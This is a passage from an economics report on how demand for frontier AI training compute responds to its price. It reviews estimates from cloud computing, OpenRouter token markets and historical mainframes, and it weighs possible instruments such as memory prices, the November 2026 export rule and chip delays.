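Even if a lab changed its plans in November, its compute would take much longer to change. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes much of its cloud spending regardless of how much its customers use its AI, while many of those customers can leave with little or no notice. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI also rents mostly on long contracts, so its chips stay in use for several years. The lenders financing Anthropic's TPUs expect to release the money in about 16 stages and to have paid out some $24 billion by summer 2027. Anthropic's compute will therefore keep growing well into 2027 under agreements from early 2026, even if it signs no new ones.

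These contracts also change how a lab responds to falling rents. The lab has to pay for its chips either way, so training on them means giving up the rent it could get from someone else. When rents fall, it would earn less by subletting and may train more, though its own bill hasn't changed. New contracts, cancellations and delayed data centres are better indicators of sentiment than the size of training runs, because they respond much earlier. Labs announce their biggest deals but rarely their cancellations, so even this evidence would tend to miss a slowdown.

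### Can sentiment be measured?

Adding a measure of investor sentiment to the regression is an imperfect way to correct the estimate, because any such measure also responds to real news about AI. For example, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Investors who became more optimistic after seeing those figures were responding to evidence.

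Whether investors' optimism is justified matters little for estimating the elasticity, because justified and unjustified optimism both raise demand at a given price. It does matter for forecasts, because unjustified optimism is more likely to disappear. It also matters when the good news results from cheaper compute, because holding share prices constant then removes part of the effect of price, just as controlling for breakthroughs does.

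Share prices are available every day, but they reflect everything that affects profits, not only beliefs about AI. AI shares might fall, for example, because investors expect new limits on data centre construction, which would reduce the supply of compute and raise its price. A fall in shares can therefore reflect news about supply as well as demand. The largest technology companies also have many other businesses, so their share prices are a noisy measure of optimism about training.

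Funding rounds are a closer measure of what a lab can spend. But a lab usually raises money because it plans to buy compute, so the size of the round is partly a result of the demand it is supposed to explain. Spending on compute can also make investors less willing to invest. Axios cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had reduced investors' appetite for its shares. A regression on data from that episode could wrongly suggest that investor pessimism makes labs buy more compute.

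Credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay over safe ones, seem better suited to measuring lenders' caution, but they are hard to interpret. For example, the two interest rates on Anthropic's chip debt differ by 2.75 percentage points, partly because of Broadcom's guarantee and partly because some lenders are repaid before others. Epoch AI therefore treats the gap as only an upper limit on the guarantee's value. The average spread on new loans could also fall just because more suppliers offered guarantees. Better models lower spreads too, because they bring a lab more revenue and make it less likely to default, and they give the lab a reason to train more.

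Revenue can serve as a rough stand-in for the value that developers expect from training. The two labs' combined revenue grew from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $30 billion two years later, or 3.8-fold a year. If expected value grew at the same rate, and compute and its price followed their usual trends, the formula from the start of this section gives an elasticity of about 0.95. It is doubtful that expected value grew this fast, since developers train for future revenue and had probably already expected much of this growth. If expected value grew only 2-fold a year, the elasticity would be 1.5. Cheaper compute also caused some of the revenue growth, because labs need chips to serve their customers, and the 0.95 estimate leaves out this effect.

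## Estimates from cloud computing, AI model use and earlier computers

Frontier labs buy compute rarely and mostly in secret, so economists have instead estimated elasticities for rented cloud servers, pay-per-use AI models and earlier computers. The estimates from cloud computing and AI use run from about 0.5 to 1.2, far below the naive elasticity of 4.5. But they mostly measure how ordinary business customers respond to one seller's or one product's price, often over a few days or weeks. A lab deciding how much compute to put into its next model faces a rather different choice.

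### Cloud servers

Cloud companies rent out virtual machines, which are slices of a physical server that each work like a separate computer. Customers can add or drop machines at short notice, so cloud computing is the easiest kind of computing power to adjust when prices change.

Jiang, Lee and Zomaya (2016), in *Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market*, found that companies' demand for computing power was extremely inelastic when they bought or rented whole servers, and modestly elastic when they used the public cloud. Hull and Sattath give the cloud estimate as 1.2, for Amazon's EC2 service in 2013.

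One possible reason for the gap is that a server's price is only part of the cost of using it. The buyer also needs a building, power and staff, so a 10% cut in the server's price might reduce the full cost by 4%. A cloud customer pays a single price that covers all of this. Companies may also have been moving to the cloud in 2013 regardless of Amazon's price cuts, in which case part of the 1.2 reflects a shift in demand.

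Later cloud estimates are lower. Hull and Sattath cite Jin, Peng and Wang's *Firm Inertia in the Public Cloud* (2026), which estimates average elasticities between 0.63 and 0.94 for different groups of virtual machines. Only one category of large customers had an elasticity slightly above 1. These are own-price elasticities, which measure how use of one group changes when only that group's price changes. They therefore include switching between groups, so the response would be smaller if all virtual machines got cheaper at once.

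Hull and Sattath also cite a 2025 working paper by Brand, Castillo, Lohani and Musolff for an elasticity of about 0.5. The paper covers a market where customers choose between on-demand machines and cheaper "spot" machines, which the cloud company can take back when it needs them.

Cloud customers may respond weakly to price because they don't act on better offers. In *Sticky Consumers and Cloud Welfare*, Jin (2026) studied customers who could move to a better product from the same provider, in the same data centre and product series. Many didn't move, even though switching costs were very low. Jin attributes this mainly to frictions inside the customers' organisations.

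Customers who did move would use more computing. Jin estimates that inertia costs the cloud provider 58% of its potential revenue, so revenue would be about 2.4 times as high without it. These customers might therefore respond strongly to better value if inertia didn't hold them back, even though their measured response to prices is weak. The 2.4 figure depends on Jin's demand model, since nobody has observed the same customers without inertia.

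Frontier labs have much more reason than a typical cloud customer to keep track of new chips, and a lab that spends billions of dollars on compute can afford a team dedicated to it. Cloud elasticities that are low because customers are inattentive therefore probably understate how strongly labs respond to prices.

### Paying for AI models by the token

The best recent data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of AI models through a single connection, paying for each token that a model reads or writes. When a model's creator publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, any company with enough chips can serve it. Several companies may then sell the same model at different prices, so economists can compare prices while holding the model constant.

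Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used such models to estimate an elasticity. Each of their 32,539 observations is the number of tokens that one provider served of one model on one day. In simplified form, their preferred regression is

$$\ln Q_{imt}=-\varepsilon\ln P_{imt}+\text{service quality}_{imt}+\gamma_{mt}+\delta_{im}+\text{error}_{imt}$$

where Q is the number of tokens that provider i served of model m on day t, and P is the price per token of the customer's input. Service quality covers how fast the provider responds and how much text it can process at once. The term γ absorbs anything that affects a model's total use on a given day, such as good publicity, and δ absorbs lasting differences between providers of the same model.

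They also ran two simpler versions:

| What the regression controls for, besides service quality | Elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The date | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| The date and the model | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| The model on each date, and each provider of each model | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The first version compares different models. Better models tend to cost more and attract more use, which hides part of the effect of price. If an excellent model costs twice as much as a poor one and sells equally well, customers seem to ignore price only because the higher quality offsets it. Controlling for the model removes this bias and nearly doubles the estimated elasticity. Controlling for lasting differences between providers changes the estimate very little.

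The last estimate has a standard error of 0.22, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 1.5. That interval includes 1, so the data don't show whether demand for one provider's tokens is elastic.

### Why switching inflates the estimate

Even a precise elasticity of 1.11 would overstate how total AI use responds to price. Suppose two companies each serve 100 million tokens of the same model a day. One cuts its price by 10% and takes 5 million tokens a day from the other, so they now serve 105 million and 95 million. Comparing the two companies, as the regression does, gives an elasticity of about 0.95. But total use hasn't changed, so the market-wide elasticity is zero.

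The regression can't correct for this. If every provider of a model cuts its price by 10% on the same day, γ absorbs the whole response. Only price differences between providers remain, and customers can respond to those by switching.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that backfire is unlikely in the short run. Backfire requires a market-wide elasticity above 1, but the market-wide figure must be well below an estimate that is barely above 1. This seems right for price changes over a few days. They don't extend the conclusion to longer periods, because companies may take months to decide where to use AI, and a price cut this week won't speed up those decisions much.

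Some of the switching is automatic. OpenRouter lets customers leave the choice of provider to its software, which takes price into account, so a provider that cuts its price can gain tokens without any customer noticing the cut.

Demand can also affect measured service quality. In the preferred regression, faster providers have slightly less use, probably because heavy use slows a provider down. The price elasticity is about the same without the service-quality controls, so this problem doesn't seem to explain the estimate. But providers may also set prices in response to demand. A provider with idle chips might cut its price because customers have left, which would make the estimated elasticity too low.

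The regression also leaves out the models most relevant to frontier labs. Most closed models, whose creators don't publish the weights, never change price after launch, so there is little price variation to study. Customers also don't choose on price alone. Open models cost about 87% less than closed ones with similar test scores, but accounted for only a quarter of tokens on OpenRouter in December 2025.

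A 2026 version for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, summarises the market's growth, prices, turnover and variety, but its abstract doesn't mention an elasticity. The 2025 paper describes its estimates as preliminary, and they are best treated that way.

### An estimate that depends on the size of the market

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a New York University thesis, includes closed models and finds a lower elasticity of 0.78. The data cover 53 models over 27 weeks from August 2025 to February 2026. Because individual models rarely change price, Lisk combined them into 20 products, such as one company's flagship models or its cheapest ones. Changes over time account for 0.02% of the price variation among individual models, but 23% among the combined products.

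Combining a company's models creates another problem. If customers switch from its expensive flagship to its cheaper model, this change in demand lowers the average price of the combined product, although neither model's price has changed. To avoid this, Lisk predicted prices from the number and quality of competing products, assuming that these affect demand for a product only through its price and its position among similar products. That assumption is doubtful in a market growing this fast, because a strong new rival can take a product's customers whatever the product's price.

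Lisk's method also needs the size of the whole market, including use that could have gone through OpenRouter but didn't. Nobody observes this, so Lisk assumed that the market was twice as large as the use on OpenRouter and then tried other sizes. The table gives each result, along with the elasticity of total OpenRouter use that Lisk's coefficients imply if all prices change by the same percentage:

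| Assumed market size, relative to observed use | Elasticity of an average product | Implied elasticity of total use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| 2 times | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 2.5 times | 1.21 | 0.07 |
| 3 times | −0.75 | none, because the model breaks down |

The elasticity doesn't move in one direction as the assumed market grows. Demand is elastic at a market size of 1.5, inelastic at 2 and elastic again at 2.5. Lisk treats the exact level as suggestive.

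The last column is calculated from the model's formula. A uniform price change doesn't change the products' relative shares, so the elasticity of total use is the price coefficient multiplied by the share of the market outside OpenRouter. In the main version, that is 0.211 × 0.5, or about 0.11, a tenth of what Demirer and colleagues found for a single provider. Much of an own-price elasticity can therefore come from switching.

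But 0.11 is a poor estimate of how total AI use responds to price. Weekly use tripled during the 27 weeks. Lisk set the market size at twice the observed use in every week, so it tripled too, and the model treats all of that growth as a demand shift. Cheaper AI may have brought in many new users, but this method couldn't detect them.

An elasticity below 1 is also odd for sellers that set their own prices. At 0.78, a seller could raise its price by 10%, sell about 7% fewer tokens and collect more revenue. Lisk suggests that AI companies may keep prices low to attract users who will later find it hard to leave. If so, the low elasticity reflects a temporary pricing strategy as well as customers' preferences.

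### From tokens to chips

OpenRouter's long-run record is hard to interpret for the same reason as the record of training compute, because the price trend depends on how price is measured. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a GPT-4-class model fell about 1,000-fold in two years. But customers moved to better models as prices fell, and the average price they paid per token stayed about the same during 2025. An analyst using that average would see rapid growth with no price cut to explain it, while one using the price of a fixed level of capability would see one of the steepest price declines on record.

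The naive elasticity formula, 1 + s/d, gives a rough figure for the second approach. Weekly tokens in Lisk's data grew about 9.4-fold a year. If the average price per token was flat, spending grew just as fast. A 1,000-fold fall over two years is about 32-fold a year, so the naive elasticity is 1 + ln 9.4/ln 32, or about 1.6.

Like the earlier naive figures, this is an upper limit. It is also rough, because the price decline and the growth in use come from different periods, and OpenRouter was gaining customers. Still, as with effective compute, the naive elasticity is much closer to 1 when the price is for a given level of capability.

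Demand for chips can be less elastic than demand for tokens, because chips make up only part of the price of a token. Suppose they make up half. If chip prices then halve, the token price falls by only 25%. With a token elasticity of 1.11, customers use 38% more tokens, so the elasticity of demand for the chips that serve them is about 0.5. This effect is weaker for frontier training, where compute is a larger share of the cost and no customer price comes between the price of chips and the demand for them.

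### Mainframes and what they made possible

Computers have been getting cheaper since the 1950s, and economists have spent nearly as long trying to estimate how much buyers respond to falling prices. The older studies examine buyers of expensive machines, so in one respect they are closer to frontier training than studies of people who spend a few dollars on tokens.

*Price elasticity and the growth of computer spending* (Tam and Hui, 1999) examines whether the elasticity stayed the same as the market grew. Tam and Hui added a price effect to standard models of how a new technology spreads and fitted the models to computer spending from 1955 to 1984, using a quality-adjusted price index. In three of the four competing models, the elasticity changed over time. They found a similar pattern in more recent spending on mainframes, the large central computers that companies and governments used.

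The growth figures don't show how fast demand would have grown at a constant price. A model of how technology spreads estimates this by assuming that adoption follows a particular curve. If the curve is wrong at some stage, the estimated price effect absorbs the error, and the elasticity can seem to change when it hasn't. Tam and Hui's result is therefore a good reason not to apply one decade's elasticity to another, but weaker evidence that buyers' sensitivity to price changed.

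Erik Brynjolfsson's *The Contribution of Information Technology to Consumer Welfare* (1996) used the demand curve to measure how much buyers gain beyond what they pay, which is the area under the curve and above the price. With four methods, it estimated that American spending on information technology produced a net gain of $50 billion to $70 billion in 1987, and that the value to consumers was about three times the cost.

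That ratio gives a rough elasticity if ε is the same at every price and above 1, because buyers' net gain is then 1/(ε − 1) times their spending. A net gain of three times spending corresponds to an elasticity of 1.33. If the threefold figure includes the cost, the net gain is twice spending and the elasticity is 1.5. Both elasticities assume that demand followed the same curve at prices far above those of 1987. They also depend on the share of growth in computer use attributed to falling prices when estimating the demand curve, so they are no better identified than the curve.

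Greenstein (1996), in *From Superminis to Supercomputers*, argues that falling prices only partly explain why computers became more valuable. Between 1968 and 1981, mainframe computing power got much cheaper, but buyers also gained capabilities that earlier machines lacked, such as searching a large database while many people were using it. One large computer could be worth more than two with half its speed and memory, because some tasks were too big for a smaller machine.

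Likewise, two models trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP each aren't a substitute for one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP if only the larger one can do the work. A price per FLOP doesn't capture this difference, because both purchases total 10²⁶ FLOP.

The arrival of larger machines can also inflate the estimated elasticity. Suppose the price of computing power falls by 20% in the year a machine twice as powerful as any before it goes on sale. A bank that has wanted such a machine for years replaces its old one and doubles its computing power. Dividing the log change in computing power by the log change in price gives an elasticity of 3.1, though the bank might have bought the larger machine at the old price per operation. Nobody could buy a working cluster of 100,000 H100s in 2020 at any price, so some of the growth in frontier training may also be due to larger systems becoming available rather than to lower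 prices.

Greenstein's own estimates cover hundreds of mainframe models, and nearly all the elasticities are well above 1. Like the OpenRouter estimates, they are for individual products that compete with close substitutes. The method also favours high values because it assumes that each seller chose the most profitable price for each machine. Such a seller would never choose a price at which demand is inelastic, because it could earn more by charging more.

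The unit of demand matters here too. The number of installed mainframes in Greenstein's sample grew 45%, from about 19,000 in 1968 to 28,000 in 1981, with some changes in which machines were counted. Total computing power grew faster because buyers replaced their machines with more powerful ones. The elasticity would therefore be much lower if demand were measured in machines rather than operations. Similarly, counting frontier training runs would miss most of the growth in training compute.

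### Assumed elasticities and redesigned systems

*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* assumes an elasticity of 0.2 to 0.7 rather than estimating it, and also tests 1.2. The choice makes a large difference over the price declines normal in computing. If the price falls tenfold, use grows 1.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.2, 5-fold at 0.7 and 16-fold at 1.2. Testing a high value is sensible, but it shows only how much the forecast depends on the elasticity, not which value is right.

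*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* argues on theoretical grounds that demand is elastic, because companies will redesign their systems around agents as AI gets cheaper.

A company that uses AI to answer customers' emails might choose between a simple system, which uses 2,000 tokens per email, and an agent, which uses 100,000 and gives a better answer, worth another 30 cents to the company. At $5 per million tokens, the agent costs 49 cents more per email, so the company uses the simple system. If the price halves, the agent costs about 25 cents more and the company switches. Its token use rises 50-fold, an elasticity of 5.6. If the price halves again, its token use doesn't change, and the elasticity is zero.

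A market of such companies can have elastic demand even if few of them respond. If 2% of companies switch to the agent when the price halves, total use doubles, so the elasticity is about 1. If 5% switch, the elasticity is 1.8.

Greenstein describes something similar for mainframes. New software and equipment overloaded the processor, so buyers upgraded it, and the larger processor made still more software practical. Greenstein doesn't attribute the whole cycle to prices, though, because inventions such as time-sharing also drove it. Similarly, companies adopted AI agents partly because tokens got cheaper and partly because models became good enough to complete long tasks, so only part of that adoption is a response to price.

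Regressions on daily or weekly prices would miss most redesigns, because companies need time to build new systems. So the argument is compatible with the low short-run estimates from OpenRouter. But it is harder to test than those estimates, because almost any growth in use can be attributed to redesigns that lower prices made possible.

### What carries over to a few very large buyers

The closest estimates differ from one another less than their markets do:

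| Market | Elasticity | What limits its use for frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's public cloud, 2013 | 1.2 | Companies were moving to the cloud anyway |
| Groups of virtual machines | 0.63 to 0.94 | Includes switching; many customers are inattentive |
| Spot and on-demand machines | about 0.5 | Customers choose between two ways of renting |
| Open models on OpenRouter, 2025 | 1.11 | Mostly measures switching between providers |
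| Groups of models on OpenRouter, 2025–2026 | 0.78 | Depends on an assumed market size |

If elasticities from 0.5 to 1.2 applied to frontier training, developers' demand at a constant price would have grown 3.3-fold to 4.2-fold a year since 2020. That is possible, but it's risky to apply the range directly because some differences between these markets and frontier training would raise the elasticity and others would lower it.

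Several of these elasticity estimates are too high because they include switching between providers. When one provider's tokens get cheaper, customers can switch to that provider without using more AI overall. A lab can also switch between sellers, for example from Nvidia's chips to Google's, but this report is about how much compute labs use in total.

Two other differences suggest that labs respond more strongly to price changes. Compute is one of a lab's largest costs, while many businesses spend little on AI compared with what they earn from the product that uses it. Labs also have years to respond, whereas the OpenRouter estimates come from daily and weekly data. The large cloud customers with an elasticity slightly above 1 are probably the closest comparison among these estimates, though even they mostly run ordinary business software.

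None of this evidence rules out a long-run elasticity of 2 for frontier training. An elasticity of 4.5 would be far above any that economists have measured for a whole computing market. The high estimates for individual mainframes don't make it more plausible, because mainframe buyers could choose a competing machine.

A small number of buyers also makes the elasticity less predictable. With thousands of cloud customers, individual decisions average out. Suppose instead that five labs each have one data centre, all the same size, and each is considering a second. The price of compute falls by 20%. If one lab decides to build, total compute eventually rises by 20% and the elasticity is 0.8. If two build, it is 1.5, and if none do, it is zero. The labs' decisions may also depend on one another, since a lab has more reason to build if it sees a rival building. An average from the cloud market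 can't predict which outcome will follow a particular price cut, even if labs and cloud customers are equally sensitive to price on average.

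## Research designs that could isolate the effect of price

Researchers could estimate the elasticity with an instrument, which is something that changes the price of compute for a reason unrelated to how much compute developers want. Nobody has found a good one for frontier training, mainly because the events that change the price most tend to be those most closely related to demand for AI.

### What an instrument has to do

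Suppose a fire closes a factory that makes networking equipment for some labs' data centres. Over the next few years, those labs pay 20% more per unit of compute than similar labs with other suppliers, and use 25% less of it. The fire did not change how much the labs wanted to train models, so the drop in compute was a response to the price. The elasticity is therefore −ln 0.75/ln 1.2, or about 1.6.

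In general, if Z is the instrument, the estimate is

$$\hat\varepsilon=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,\ln C)}{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,\ln P)}=\varepsilon-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,u)}{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,\ln P)}$$

where u is again the demand shift. The estimate is right if Z moves the price and has no connection with u. Price data can show whether Z moves the price. No data can show that Z is unrelated to u, because nobody observes u, so a researcher has to argue for that from knowledge of the market.

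An instrument with a small effect on price is risky because it magnifies the error from any unrelated difference in demand. If the fire had raised the price by only 2%, and the affected labs had wanted 5% less compute for other reasons, the estimate would overstate the elasticity by about 2.6.

Labs also have to be able to buy as much as they want at the going price. If they can't, the amount they use depends on what sellers allot them, and even a random price change won't reveal their demand.

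### Memory chips

AI chips need a lot of memory, so higher memory prices raise the price of compute. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the main kind of working memory, rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments grew only about 4%. The average price therefore rose about 4.5-fold. If memory had made up 10% of the cost of compute, the increase would have raised the price of compute by about 35%.

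Counterpoint attributes the surge in memory prices to AI data centres, so using those prices as an instrument gives an estimate that is too low. Suppose the true elasticity is 1 and a lab's demand at a constant price rises 50% in the year that memory makes compute 35% more expensive. The lab would use 11% more compute, and the estimated elasticity would be −0.35. The estimate could still serve as a lower limit, but a limit below zero is uninformative because we already expect that higher prices don't increase demand.

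A cut in the supply of memory would be a better instrument if it were unrelated to AI. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that manufacturers were restricting shipments and that industry sources expected supply from the leading ones to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. But manufacturers set shipments partly according to what AI companies will pay, so a deliberate cut isn't independent of demand.

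Many large buyers don't pay the current price. Han (2026) reports in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* that AI and cloud companies increasingly sign three- to five-year contracts. If a lab's contract fixes its price, an analyst who uses current prices will record an increase the lab never faced and conclude that the lab doesn't respond to price.

These contracts might eventually provide a better instrument than memory prices. A company whose contract ends in 2028 will face new prices two years before one whose contract ends in 2030, and both companies chose those dates long before they knew what they would want in 2028. The comparison would fail if the companies that expected to grow fastest signed the longest contracts, which seems quite possible.

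### Export controls and the November 2026 rule

US export controls raise the cost of compute for Chinese labs but not directly for American ones. The government has also changed them several times since October 2022, so researchers have more than one event to study.

Chinese companies had got around earlier controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US rule that took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that supplies significant compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence.

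Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits per operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s, which at 30% utilization would perform about 7 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. The rule therefore affects any Chinese lab that trains abroad at close to frontier scale.

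A week after the rule took effect, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese lab, expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost access to overseas compute. This looks like a measurement of how demand responds to more expensive compute. If every model takes the same amount of compute, and the gap is the time Moonshot needs to obtain that compute, then doubling the gap means using half as much compute each year.

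Losing access to compute isn't a price increase, so the best we can do is ask what price increase would have made Moonshot choose to halve its compute. The price would have had to quadruple at an elasticity of 0.5, double at 1, and rise by 41% at 2. Moonshot's forecast is consistent with all three elasticities, so we can't use it to choose among them.

Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, put the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips at $2.8 million on 9 November. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, reported that a B300 server cost up to $3.4 million on Shenzhen's grey market by 25 November. If both prices are for the same equipment, the increase is up to about 21%. These prices would be a poor measure of what Moonshot pays, since a lab can't rely on smugglers for a cluster of thousands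 of chips, and they include a premium for legal risk.

The gap between releases is also a poor measure of compute. American labs have made it harder for rivals to train models on their outputs, and The Business Times reported that these safeguards had already helped delay the next flagship model of another Chinese lab, Z.AI. In July, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) described plans for a model significantly larger than Kimi K3, which Moonshot had just released. If the new model needs twice the compute, the gap doubles even if Moonshot's yearly compute stays the same.

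Moonshot was already short of compute before the rule. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, reports that the company stopped taking new subscribers in July because it had too few chips. Its compute before November therefore doesn't show how much it wanted at the old price, so a before-and-after comparison has no reliable baseline.

The timing of the rule was only partly independent of Chinese demand. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, which is a trigger closer to random than a review of how much compute China uses. But the scandal involved a company accused of smuggling Nvidia chips into China, and smuggling is most profitable when Chinese demand is strong. Buyers also had warning. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote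 Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, from the law firm Wiley, describes the rule as "long-awaited", and Downing reports that Nvidia was already requiring its cloud partners to keep 51% of their business non-Chinese. Labs that expect controls have a reason to stock up beforehand, which would make the later drop in purchases look larger than it is.

The rule might work better as an instrument for estimating other buyers' demand. When Chinese customers have to leave the market, other buyers can get the chips those customers would have used more cheaply, for a reason unrelated to the other buyers' own plans. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) reports that Asian data centres were trying to sell their spare capacity in the US, and that the rent of a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November.

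The rent had been falling throughout October, so the rule probably caused only part of the 7% drop. Even if it caused the whole drop, labs with an elasticity of 1 would want only about 7% more compute, far too little to see in budgets that triple or quadruple every year. New chips were also hard to get. Stan cites waits of 26 to 40 weeks for new B300 orders, and Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* reports that Nvidia told partners in the region it was temporarily suspending shipments.

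The rule exempts the systems that choose posts and products for users of social media and online shops. A researcher with a Chinese internet company's records could therefore compare its compute for training with its compute for recommendations, before and after the rule. This would control for anything that affected the whole company, such as a bad year for profits. But demand for training and recommendations may grow at different rates, and the exemption gives companies a reason to report training as something else.

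### New chips, accidents and late power

A new generation of chips can nearly halve the price of compute. If Nvidia released one every second year regardless of demand, comparing years with and without a release would give a good estimate of the elasticity. But Nvidia has more reason to hurry a chip to market when AI is booming, so this comparison can overstate the elasticity. Suppose the true elasticity is 1, and demand at a constant price grows 4.5-fold in release years and 3-fold in other years. If the price halves in release years and is otherwise constant, compute grows 9-fold in release years and 3-fold in other years, and the estimated elasticity is 1.6.

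Buyers who wait for the next chip also make demand look more responsive to price than it is, because they shift purchases from the year before the release to the year after.

An unexpected delay in a chip's release would avoid both problems. If engineers find a flaw in a nearly finished chip, developers face the old price for a few more months, and neither their demand nor their expectations caused the delay. The same is true of an earthquake or a power failure at a chip factory. These events are probably the best instruments available, but they have been rare, and most last only months. Since labs plan their data centres years ahead, their response over a few months could be close to zero even if their long-run elasticity is 2.

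Late electricity connections are more common and usually affect one lab at a time, so other labs can serve as a comparison. The affected lab has to rent replacement capacity at short notice, which costs more. But the delays aren't random either, because a lab in a hurry to expand is more likely to accept a site where the power might come late. The labs that face higher prices therefore tend to be the ones that want the most compute, which makes the estimate understate how much demand responds to price.

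### Comparing labs with different suppliers

Google trains on its own chips, while many other labs depend on Nvidia's. Their costs therefore don't move exactly together, and a researcher could ask whether the labs whose compute got cheaper fastest also expanded fastest. With a panel, meaning data on several labs over several years, the equation is

$$\ln C_{it}=\alpha_i+\gamma_t-\varepsilon\ln P_{it}+v_{it}$$

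for lab i in year t. The term α covers lasting differences between labs, such as Google's greater wealth. The term γ covers anything that affects all labs equally in a given year, such as the excitement after ChatGPT or a fall in the stock market. Only v, the part of demand particular to one lab in one year, can still bias the estimate.

Suppose the price of compute falls by a factor of 1.6 for Google and 1.4 for a lab that buys from Nvidia, and their compute grows 5-fold and 4.5-fold, respectively. The elasticity is ln(5/4.5)/ln(1.6/1.4), or about 0.8. Comparing the two removes the large common growth that made the naive elasticity so misleading.

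However, small differences in strategy now change the estimate a lot. If Google would have expanded 10% more than the other lab even at identical prices, the corrected elasticity is 0.1, and at 20% more it is negative. Labs differ by much more than this. One may put its chips into a single huge training run while another spends a year on smaller reasoning models, and these choices may have nothing to do with prices.

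Demirer and colleagues could use this approach for tokens because some open models had more than 20 providers selling nearly the same product. Open models' prices also changed often, in 10.5% of weekly observations weighted by use, compared with 0.9% for closed models. Frontier training has no equivalent because there are only a few labs and no two are alike.

It is also unclear what price Google faces for compute. If that price is the rent Google gives up rather than its manufacturing cost, it may move almost exactly like everyone else's, leaving little difference in price changes to compare.

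Labs also choose their suppliers. If a lab that plans to expand switches to cheaper chips first, its price falls because its demand is rising. A researcher can avoid this problem by predicting each lab's price from its starting mix of suppliers and using that prediction as an instrument for the actual price. For example, if Nvidia compute gets 30% cheaper and Google's gets 40% cheaper, the predicted price falls 31% for a lab that started with 90% Nvidia chips and the rest Google's, and 38% for one that started with 20% Nvidia chips. The instrument still fails if the labs that started with Google's chips were going to grow faster anyway.

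Even a perfect comparison between labs that pay different prices might not measure how total compute responds when the price changes for everyone. In the earlier contest between three labs for a fixed prize, halving the price for everyone doubles total compute, an elasticity of 1. If only one lab's price halves, it ends up with three times as much compute as each rival, so comparing labs gives an elasticity of 1.6. This estimate is higher partly because the rivals buy less compute, which they wouldn't do if chips got cheaper for all three labs.

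### How much data an estimate needs

Even without bias, there may be too few years of data to estimate the elasticity precisely. Suppose, for illustration, that yearly demand shocks have a standard deviation of 0.5 in logarithms and yearly price changes have one of 0.25. These values seem reasonable for an industry this volatile, and they imply that demand at a constant price is about 65% above trend in a typical good year.

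If price changes are completely unrelated to demand, the standard error after T years is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\varepsilon)\approx\frac{\sigma_u}{\sigma_P\sqrt{T}}=\frac{0.5}{0.25\sqrt{10}}\approx 0.63$$

for ten years. If the estimate came out at exactly 1, its 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to 2.2. That is too wide to tell a fixed budget from a strong response to price, or from no response at all. Getting the standard error down to 0.25 would take 64 years.

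Using an instrument makes the estimate even less precise, because the estimate then relies only on the price movement that the instrument causes. If the correlation between the instrument and the price is 0.5, the standard error doubles to 1.26, and reducing it to 0.25 would take 256 years of data.

Using 40 quarters of data would cut the standard error from 0.63 to 0.32 only if demand and price shocks were independent from quarter to quarter. A boom in demand usually lasts more than one quarter, so neighbouring quarters repeat much of the same information. Quarterly changes also mostly capture the short-run response.

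Comparing labs is more promising. Suppose 80% of the variance of demand shocks is common to all labs, so removing it leaves a standard deviation of 0.22. Suppose also that price changes differ between labs with a standard deviation of only 0.1. Five labs over ten years then give a standard error of about 0.35, nearly half the figure for a single series, provided that the labs' own shocks are unrelated to their prices. Even Demirer and colleagues, with hundreds of times as many observations, had a standard error of 0.22, partly because they allowed for dependence between one provider's results on different days.

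A cloud company could avoid most of these problems by giving a 20% discount to half its customers at random. If the logarithm of customers' compute has a standard deviation of 1, the company would need about 1,300 customers to estimate the elasticity with a standard error of 0.25. This is feasible with startups and university groups but impossible with frontier labs, because there are only a handful of them and they would negotiate their prices.

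### Bounds instead of a single number

A precise estimate is unlikely soon, so it may be better to report a range. An analyst can choose a defensible range for how fast demand would have grown at a constant price, then use the earlier formula to calculate the elasticity at each end.

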